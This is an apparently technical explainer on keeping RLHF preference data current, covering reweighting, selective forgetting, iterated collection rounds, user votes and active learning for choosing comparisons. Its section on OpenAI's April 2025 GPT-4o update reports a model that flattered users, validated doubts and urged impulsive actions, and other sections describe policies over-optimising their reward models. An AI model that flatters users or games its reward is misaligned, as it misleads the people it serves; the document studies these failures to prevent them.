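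All of this assumes that the newest preferences are the ones to follow. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the wider problem that preferences differ between regions and groups as well as over time. Its versions of DPO train for the worst case within a range of preference distributions close to the stored data. This may suit a developer who expects change but can't predict its direction. However, guarding against the worst case usually reduces performance somewhat in the average case, and it can't correct a label the developer already knows is wrong.

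### Reweighting towards the current policy's responses

If the policy has changed but the labels are still right, age is a poor guide to which comparisons matter. An old comparison between two answers that the current policy might still write is more useful than a newer one between answers it would never write. Ackermann and colleagues developed off-policy corrected reward modelling for this case. It gives each comparison the weight

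$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(B \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that originally generated responses A and B. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The method requires no new responses and no new labels.

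Training proceeds in rounds. The developer trains the policy against the first reward model, calculates the weights, refits the reward model on the same comparisons and continues training the policy. The penalty for moving too far now keeps the policy close to the version from the end of the previous round rather than to the starting model.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a large public reward model instead of human raters. They used the model both to label the comparisons and to measure how often each final policy's answers beat a reference answer.

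| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and only 2 to 4 points for chat. The first row averages three training runs, but every other row comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled and judged the summaries, the win rate also rose, from 57.0% with standard RLHF to 70.4% after three rounds.

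The reweighting itself may have contributed little. In a separate run on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds, a gain of 1.1 points that is well within the variation between training runs, though a third round raised it to 71.7%.

The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison whose pair of responses has become a million times less likely still counts 98.6% as much as one whose pair is as likely as before. Without this flattening, the weights can become extreme, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. If the current policy is just 10% more likely to choose each token in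 two 50-token summaries, the comparison's unflattened weight is about 14,000. A handful of comparisons could then dominate the fit, and the theoretical limit on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Powers up to 0.03, which flatten the weights less, also beat standard RLHF but gave no clear improvement over 0.001.

To calculate the weights, developers need the probability that the source model gave to each stored response. They can recover this for their own past models if they have kept those models, but often not for responses from another company's model. Reweighting also cannot add anything that the dataset lacks. For example, if the policy has started to answer with tables and no stored response contains one, developers have to collect new comparisons.

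### When only some preferences change

An age discount gives every comparison from the same month the same weight. But someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still wants accurate ones, and most other users may not have changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) studies a system that forgets selectively. A small reward model picks which of several candidate responses to show each user and learns from the user's rating. The language models that write the responses stay the same.

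The reward model represents each pairing of a user and a response as a vector of 128 features, $g$. A matrix, $A^{-1}$, tracks the remaining uncertainty about each combination of these features, and the uncertainty of the prediction for a response is $\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1} g}$. In standard methods, every rating permanently reduces this uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty can therefore stay low after a change in taste has made a prediction wrong, and the system then rarely tries other responses that would reveal the mistake.

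PEARL keeps a running average of the prediction errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, it restores some uncertainty along the features of the response it misjudged:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^\top$$

Here $r$ is the user's rating, $\hat r$ is the prediction and $\eta$ is a small constant. Larger errors restore more uncertainty, and confidence about unrelated features stays the same. PEARL also tries uncertain responses more often with users whose ratings it has been predicting badly.

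The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers inverted all the ratings of some users, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, from 0 to 1, with the ratings of half the users inverted.

| How the system handled old evidence | Average rating |
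|---|---|
| Selective forgetting (PEARL) | 0.641 |
| Complete reset of uncertainty when errors were high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without forgetting | 0.616 |
| Mild uniform forgetting | 0.614 |
| Stronger uniform forgetting | 0.581 |
| Only recent evidence (best of three window lengths) | 0.560 |
| Random choice of response | 0.542 |
| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

Mild uniform forgetting was no better than none, and stronger uniform forgetting was worse. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for a system that always showed the response with the highest predicted rating. Selective forgetting therefore lowered the score very little when it wasn't needed.

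Selective forgetting clearly helped only when at least half the users changed suddenly. When a quarter of them did, PEARL scored 0.651 with selective forgetting and 0.649 without. When three-quarters changed gradually and then settled, it scored 0.641 with and 0.639 without. These scores come after ten passes through the same interactions, and real users won't rate the same answers ten times. On the first pass, with a quarter of users changed, PEARL did 1.3 points worse than always showing the response with the highest predicted rating. Because the researchers inverted everything about a user's taste, they did not test someone who starts wanting longer answers but still cares about accuracy.

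PEARL chooses responses for live users rather than repairing stored comparisons. A developer could apply its idea to stored comparisons by measuring the reward model's errors on fresh comparisons for each topic and user group, then down-weighting old comparisons only for the topics and groups where errors have risen. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's experiments don't show whether this would work.

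### When a repair removes good data

Dropping a dataset because some labels are outdated can waste most of it. With 12% of preferences reversed, as in the example audit, a developer who discards everything loses 88 valid labels for every 12 outdated ones. The harm from keeping the outdated labels depends on how they are distributed. If they are spread evenly, an answer that 80% of people prefer is still labelled as better about 73% of the time, so the reward model ranks it correctly but by a smaller margin. If most of them concern self-harm, the reward model may learn the wrong preference on that subject. It is worth checking which topics contain the reversals before choosing a repair for the whole dataset.

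Down-weighting by age can leave rare topics with almost no weight. Suppose the developer in the 12-month example bought 200 comparisons about tax in the first month and none since. If weights are multiplied by 0.9 each month, the tax comparisons make up 0.9% of the total weight, compared with 1.7% under equal weighting. If the multiplier is 0.5, all 200 together count for less than one new comparison.

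Old labels also go out of date at different rates. The lay summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of asking how good language models are at maths, which called for very different answers in 2020 and 2025. Asking how to boil an egg did not, but a discount based on age alone treats both questions the same way. To correct for this, the developer can rescale the weights so that each topic keeps its original share of the total. Newer comparisons then count more than older ones on the same topic, and the 200 tax comparisons keep their full weight until the developer collects newer ones. The developer can also set a slower discount for topics where an audit finds few changes.

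Relabelling can waste money if the developer overwrites old labels with new ones that differ only because raters are inconsistent. Suppose each label has an 80% chance of matching the majority view. Overwriting leaves that chance at 80%, while keeping the old label, adding two new ones and taking the majority raises it to about 90%, provided the raters' errors are independent. Keeping all three labels also shows when raters disagreed, so the reward model can learn to score those two responses closer together.

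## Collecting new comparisons from the current model and its users

Only new comparisons can cover requests and answers that are missing from the stored data. Each training run changes the policy, so collecting new comparisons once is rarely enough.

### One round of collection

A round of 2,000 comparisons might go like this. The developer:

1. draws 2,000 prompts at random from the last few months of use, with extra prompts on rare subjects that matter, such as self-harm
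2. has the latest policy write two responses to each prompt
3. sends the pairs to raters, who choose under the current labelling standard
4. checks how many of the new choices the existing reward model predicts, and sets 200 comparisons aside for later tests
5. adds the other 1,800 to the stored data and retrains the reward model
6. trains the policy against the new reward model
7. has raters compare the new policy's answers with the old policy's, and begins the next round with whichever wins.

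Testing the existing reward model on the new comparisons shows how outdated it has become, at no extra labelling cost. Developers have to run this test before retraining, because afterwards the model has already been trained on those comparisons.

Older policies could also write some of the responses, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that this would largely repeat comparisons the developer already has, and the developer would still have to pay for new labels. A round can last months or a single training step. Google DeepMind has compared single-step rounds, known as fully online training, with offline and periodic training.

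### What developers have disclosed

Wolf and colleagues trace the cycle to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on an early assistant. Anthropic's reward model was unreliable on high-scoring responses, which the researchers attributed to a lack of data on them. Repeating the cycle helped because each improved policy wrote more good responses for raters to compare. Anthropic restarted the policy from the same checkpoint in every round, so earlier rounds affected the new policy only through the reward model.

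In the interface Lambert describes, a rater held a conversation with the model, chose between two responses at the end and could add notes. The rating scale had eight points and no option for a tie, but training used only which response the rater preferred. A year later, Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

Recent reports from the largest developers give much less detail. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each update involved new training after the text-prediction stage, with rewards based on several criteria, including whether answers were correct and whether users liked them.

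OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, lists users, human trainers and researchers among the sources of training data. OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5.6 in 2026. The GPT-5 card's section on data doesn't give the number of comparisons or rounds. Nie and colleagues' account of Meta's chat characters is much more informative than either card because it gives accuracy figures for successive batches.

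Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public sets of human comparisons are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. A team planning its first collection therefore has few examples to copy, and many teams skip human data.

### Buying labels in weekly batches

Developers often buy comparisons from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters, and the vendor's timetable then determines how quickly the comparisons arrive. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The developer reads the early batches to find where raters have misunderstood the instructions, then corrects the wording. It should expect to discard a larger share of these comparisons than of later ones.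 The later batches are bigger, and by week four or five they should be visibly improving the model.

This timetable is hard to change because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and a developer has to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. If the policy isn't ready by then, the developer can't always pause collection.

Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes Hugging Face's first purchase of human comparisons. The team could not get meaningful gains on its tests over six weeks, but it still had to use up the contract, so it spent the last weeks collecting comparisons between responses from models it had little confidence in. Such comparisons may be out of date on delivery, because the team may never develop those models further.

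Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 comparisons in weekly batches of 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 2,500. If the developer switches to an improved policy after week three, 70% of the comparisons will contain responses from that policy. Delaying the switch by two weeks cuts the share to 25% for the same price.

Lambert warns that data that don't fit smoothly into a training pipeline often go stale, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth never contribute to a final model. The best precaution is to rehearse a complete round before the first delivery, with staff labelling a few hundred pairs and taking them from the vendor's file format to a trained policy. It also helps if the contract lets the developer replace the model behind the raters' interface. Delays matter less for human-written example answers, because the developer trains the base model on them directly, whichever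 policy is current.

### What to carry from one round to the next

After several rounds, a developer has several batches of comparisons, several reward models and several policies. Wolf and colleagues tested what to do with each. They ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters and even smaller reward models, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the comparisons and evaluate the final policies. This let them see when a policy's score was rising but its quality was not.

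| Carried forward | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest batch only, a fixed-size sample from all batches, or everything | Keeping everything worked best, and the sample slightly beat the newest batch |
| Reward models | The newest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smallest reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the original model, continue from the last policy, or start between the last round's beginning and end | Restarting was the most reliable |

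The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far a policy had moved from the original model. It is zero when two models give every response the same probability. In the first round, the quality score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

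The advantage of keeping everything seems to come mainly from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons had four times as many as one trained on only the newest batch. When the researchers held the total constant, mixing old and new comparisons was only slightly better than using new ones alone. So a developer who can train on everything should probably do so, but there is little reason to expect old comparisons to be more useful than the same number of new ones.

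Combining reward models looked more promising when they had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. Using the average or lowest score across the reward models from every round then gave results close to those from keeping all the comparisons. The drawback is that every reward model has to score every response during training.

Results depended heavily on the starting policy. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average quality stayed at or below zero on the judge's scale in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting avoids inheriting a bad policy but discards whatever the last policy had learned.

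Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the previous round's policy in their reweighting experiments and saw gains. The results may differ because the studies optimised their policies to different degrees. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, so many policies had already deteriorated by the end of a round. They suggest stopping training earlier when a later round will build on the result.

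Further rounds of retraining may not converge on a stable model. A theorem guarantees convergence under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in scores can lead the policy to quite different answers. Average scores can also be misleading. The reward model's average score got closer to the stand-in rater's from round to round, but in every round their spreads of scores moved apart once the policy had changed enough.

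The simulated rater's preferences never changed and the prompts always came from the same source, so the experiments support keeping old comparisons when only the policy has changed. If the labelling standard has also changed, the developer should relabel the affected comparisons before adding them to the new batch. The small size of the policy is probably less of a concern, because earlier work found that policy size did not affect the shape of the over-optimisation curve.

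### Why a system needs feedback after it acts

Preferences can also change between rounds, and a system that is confident about an old preference has no reason to ask about it again. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in assistants that keep written notes on what each user likes. These assistants can ask before acting ("Which drink do you prefer?") or accept a correction afterwards ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"). They proved that if preferences switch and the assistant never uses corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

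The proof uses a single switch. Suppose the assistant faces $T$ tasks, the user wants Coke at first, and at some random task the user starts wanting Sprite. Nothing in the requests reveals when this happens. An assistant that ignores corrections must therefore choose its drinks without any information about the timing. If it brings Coke on task $t$, it is wrong in the $t$ cases out of $T$ where the switch has already come. If it brings Sprite, it is wrong in the other $T-t$. Even the best plan, changing to Sprite halfway, makes an average of

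$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(t,\;T-t)\approx\frac{T}{4}$$

mistakes, or 25 in 100 tasks. An assistant that learns from corrections makes at most one mistake per switch.

That limit of one mistake depends on generous assumptions: the user corrects every mistake truthfully, the correction reveals the right action, and the preference then stays fixed until the next switch. Someone who changes ten habits at once, or says only "not that one", would see more mistakes.

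The claim that corrections are necessary also depends on the assistant asking questions only when it is unsure. An assistant that asked every 20 tasks whether the user still wanted Coke would discover the switch after about 10 mistakes on average. Developers can similarly relabel a random sample of old comparisons at regular intervals, including ones the reward model already predicts confidently.

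Liang and colleagues then tested assistants on simulated users, 40 with household tasks and 20 with online shopping. The assistants learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took another test. The table gives the percentage of test tasks they got right.

| Feedback the assistant used | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
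|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

On household tasks, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and rarely asked anything. But in shopping the same method improved after the change, so asking in advance was useful there. Adding questions to corrections helped by at most 3.4 points, though it reduced mistakes while the assistants were still learning.

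These were severe tests of memory because the researchers systematically reversed the household users' preferences and reshuffled the shoppers', whereas most people change a few tastes at a time. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Real users will also often close the window without explaining what went wrong.

### Users as a source of labels

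When users do respond, their feedback concerns current requests and the current model, and it reflects what people want now. A product can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes or occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several images for each prompt and uses people's selections in training.

Users provide a comparison directly when they choose between two answers. When they give a single answer a thumbs-up, the developer has to pair it with another answer or use a training method designed for single votes, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization. Chen and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena suggested that choices may also stay current for longer than single votes.

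The people who vote aren't a random sample of users. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with an answer, and 0.5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up while 3% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. Then 40% of the votes will be negative, although only 10% of users were dissatisfied. If voting rates differ between topics or countries, the votes will misrepresent those too.

Users also follow no labelling standard. They may not know whether an answer about medication is correct, and they usually vote before acting on it. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. The worry is that this could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of the truth. Paid raters can judge other people's conversations, but users nearly always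 vote on answers to their own questions.

User data had already misled Meta in this way with version 12 of its chat characters. The reward model trained on user traffic favoured that version, but users engaged with it less deeply.

### The GPT-4o episode

The best-documented failure involving user votes is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, which made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

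OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

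An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can combine to do harm. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.5 points more than a flattering one, while user votes give the flattering answer 0.7 points more. If votes count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer still wins, by 0.5 to 0.35. Then another change cuts the honest answer's margin in the main reward to 0.3. The honest answer would still win without the votes, but with them the flattering answer wins by 0.35 to 0.3, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards flattery across many conversations.

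OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, but its account doesn't establish how much of the damage the votes caused. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the votes and kept the rest. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed to catch the sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured thumbs votes, choices between answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to win, so it was unlikely to show that approval had become a bad guide. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the user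 data were good.

### What has changed since

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users appear to like the model. It also planned to give volunteers early access to some models and to take expert testers' impressions more seriously.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. Training on such scores would be expected to lower them, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a different grader did the testing. The results from random samples of live traffic are more convincing. Sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying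 users than with the latest GPT-4o, though OpenAI described these figures as preliminary.

OpenAI has continued to use signals from users. When GPT-5 launched, a router decided whether each question went to the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI trained it continuously on users' preferences, their switches between models and measured correctness. Training a router on these signals is probably safer than training the models themselves on them, since a routing mistake sends a question to the wrong model but doesn't make either model more flattering. Including correctness also means that the router isn't trained on approval alone.

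Outside experts and early-access partners now have more of a say, before or after release. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to improve responses to people in distress, and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before the launch. These partners are unlikely to be typical users, and it remains unclear how much weight ordinary users' votes now carry in training.

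A developer can check for this bias by taking 300 recent user choices between two answers and asking raters to judge the same pairs under the labelling standard, without seeing what the users chose. Some disagreement is normal, but if users consistently preferred the more flattering answer when they disagreed with the raters, the developer should reduce the weight of user votes or keep them out of the reward.

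User votes that are kept out of the reward can still help find prompts worth labelling. The developer can take conversations that received a thumbs-down, have the current policy write two new answers to each, and send the pairs to raters. Some prompts should also come from conversations with a thumbs-up or no vote, because users rarely give flattering answers a thumbs-down.

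## Choosing which comparisons to send to people

If a policy generates 16 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, there are 120 possible pairs per prompt and 240,000 in total. A developer who can afford 2,000 labels has to leave out more than 99% of them. The simplest option is to choose pairs at random. Active learning instead uses an acquisition rule, a formula that ranks unlabelled comparisons by how useful their labels should be.

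Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe a typical loop. The developer:

1. draws a large random batch of prompts
2. has the current policy write two responses to each
3. scores every pair with the acquisition rule
4. sends the highest-scoring pairs to raters
5. retrains the policy on all the labels collected so far, and repeats the loop until the labelling budget runs out.

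A developer can use a rule to choose prompts, pairs of responses or both. Muldrew and colleagues' combined method ranks prompts first, then ranks pairs of responses to the top prompts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) take prompts in random order, have the policy write 16 responses to each, and use a rule only to choose which two responses to compare. They leave the choice of prompts to future work. Choosing which stored comparisons to relabel needs a different kind of rule, because they already have labels and the aim is to find the wrong ones.

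### Uncertain models and divided raters

The simplest rule needs only one reward model. If the model gives response A a probability $p$ of being preferred, the entropy of that prediction is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so ranking by entropy puts the comparisons with $p$ closest to 0.5 first.

Muldrew and colleagues use "predictive entropy" for something else, the policy's uncertainty about what to write. They estimate it for a prompt $x$ by sampling $N$ responses:

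$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi(y_n \mid x)$$

Open-ended prompts score higher than prompts with one obvious answer. Prompts that call for long answers also tend to score higher, whether or not a rater's choice would be informative, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

A reward model may predict 50% because raters are divided or because it was trained on too few similar comparisons. The prediction's entropy is the same in both cases, but more labels would help only in the second, since they wouldn't make divided raters agree.

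Developers can separate the two with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where the data settle the answer and differ elsewhere. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way and found that they disagreed about the same responses more than superficial noise would explain.

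Suppose an ensemble of five predicts the chance that raters will prefer the first response in each of three pairs.

| Pair | The five predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |

Entropy of the mean ranks A and B equally, while variance ranks B higher. All five members predict that raters will split evenly on A, so more labels would probably just confirm this. Their predictions for B conflict, so a label will show some of them to be wrong.

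The uncertainty in a single label is the sum of two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1-p_k) + \text{Var}(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of member $k$, $\bar p$ is the mean and $K$ is the number of members. The average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which member was right. The variance is the model uncertainty. The total is 0.25 for both A and B, but for A it consists entirely of expected disagreement among raters. For B it is 0.15 of disagreement and 0.10 of model uncertainty.

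Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, makes the same separation with entropy. It subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their mean:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

This gives 0.22 for B and zero for A and C. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the ideal question as one the model is uncertain about but a person can answer clearly.

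Asghari and colleagues choose the pair with the highest variance in predicted choice probability across 100 ensemble members. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a rater's choice would decide between two different answers.

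An ensemble doesn't have to be many times the size of a single reward model. The ten models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* took up about 90 GB of storage, but Asghari and colleagues put their 100 members on top of a single shared language model, which added well under 5% to its parameters. The drawback is that if the shared model represents two importantly different answers in almost the same way, every member will score them almost equally and the pair will look evenly matched.

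*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) removes toss-ups before choosing pairs by dropping any pair for which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.6. For a single prediction, that means a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. This would remove pair A, at 0.69, and keep B, at 0.47. But the filter dropped far more examples just after it was switched on than later, when the ensemble had learned from more labels, so at least some of the early "toss-ups" were probably pairs the ensemble had not yet learned to judge.

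### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a label should narrow the range of plausible reward models. Suppose the reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of its features, and let $x$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. The information in a set of comparisons is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first response in comparison $i$. The weight $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a predicted toss-up and 0.0475 for a pair like C, so it takes about five labels on pairs like C to provide as much information as one label on a toss-up with the same feature difference. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

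To rank comparisons, a developer has to reduce this matrix to a single number. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, uses the determinant. On a logarithmic scale, one more comparison increases it by

$$\log\left(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top \Sigma\, x\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the current uncertainty about the feature weights. A comparison scores highly if its outcome is open and the two responses differ in ways that the reward model hasn't learned to value. A toss-up scores low once the model knows the relevant weights well, because $x^\top\Sigma\,x$ is then small.

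The final layer of a neural reward model usually computes a weighted sum of its inputs, even though the full model is not a weighted sum of fixed features. Shen and colleagues treat the final layer's inputs as the features and apply the formula to that layer.

### Rules that look for the best response or the widest gap

Some rules come from the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and often aims to find the best option. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compare several of these with two new rules. They use an ensemble to give each response a mean score and a range of plausible scores. They then calculate an optimistic probability $\overline p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$, using the top of $i$'s range and the bottom of $j$'s, and a pessimistic probability $\underline p_{ij}$, using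 the bottom of $i$'s range and the top of $j$'s.

In an invented example, four responses to one prompt have scores of 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.8 ± 0.3, 0.5 ± 1.0 and −1.5 ± 0.2.

| Rule | How it chooses | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | The predicted chance closest to 50% | 1 and 2 |
| InfoMax | The largest $\overline p_{ij} - \underline p_{ij}$, the widest range of plausible outcomes | 2 and 3 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draws two random sets of plausible scores and takes the best response in each | Usually 1 and 2 |
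| MaxMinLCB | The response with the highest worst-case $\underline p_{ij}$, and the rival most likely to beat it | 1 and 2 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Takes the best response in one random draw and the worst in another | Usually 1 and 4 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest $\overline p_{ij}$, the best case for a clear win | 1 and 4 |

InfoMax picks responses 2 and 3 because response 2 might win anywhere from 50% to 93% of the time. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB concentrate on the strongest candidates, which helps find the best response but gives the reward model few bad ones to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two new rules, choose a pair with a wide gap in predicted quality. Both still allow for uncertainty, so either could choose response 3 instead of response 4 if response 3's range were wide enough that it might be terrible.

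Rules that select pairs with a wide gap in quality need candidate responses that vary widely. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses with 30 language models from 12 families. A developer who samples only from the current policy will usually find narrower gaps.

### Why close calls and wide gaps compete

DRTS and DeltaUCB draw on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. When one response is much better, the label is likely to be right and gives the policy a clear direction to move in. When the two are close in quality, the rater may pick either one, and DPO then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the other even if it was barely better.

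For fitting a reward model, by contrast, the most useful comparisons are those the model is unsure about. If the model already gives response A a 95% chance of being preferred, a label that confirms this changes the model very little. Close calls show where one response stops being better than the other, and pairs that different versions of the reward model score differently show which version is right. As a compromise, Shen and colleagues recommend comparing varied responses with moderate differences in reward.

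Muldrew and colleagues also prefer wide gaps, but for a different reason. For each pair they calculate the difference between the two DPO scores,

$$|\hat r(x, y_1) - \hat r(x, y_2)|$$

and choose the pairs where it is largest, hoping to catch the policy when it is confidently wrong. DPO multiplies each training update by $\sigma(\hat r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat r_{\text{chosen}})$, so surprising labels produce bigger updates. If the scores differ by 3, the multiplier is 0.95 when the label contradicts the model and 0.05 when it agrees.

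But a tied pair has a multiplier of 0.5 whichever response the rater chooses. Pairs with a gap of 3 have a higher average multiplier only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. Without that many errors, the multiplier alone doesn't justify choosing them, though the policy may still learn more from them because the size of the update also depends on how much the responses differ.

These rules are easy to get backwards. *CoAct* (2026), which uses Muldrew and colleagues' rule as a baseline, describes it as choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps, but the rule in the original paper chooses those with the largest. A developer who copies a rule from a later paper should check the original, because sorting in the wrong direction selects the pairs the rule was meant to leave out.

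### Zhao and Jun's objection to classical design

Classical experimental design aims to make estimates precise. D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the feature weights, while G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any single prediction. Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these goals concern only the width of a confidence interval. To predict which response people prefer, a developer also needs to know whether the interval includes zero.

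Suppose the estimated score gap for pair D is 4, with an interval from 2 to 6. For pair E it is 0.3, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.1. A rule that looks only at width picks D, although every plausible value already favours the same response. Zhao and Jun would label E, because its winner is still in doubt. Their simpler algorithm picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

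which is −2 for D and 0.5 for E. A positive score is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

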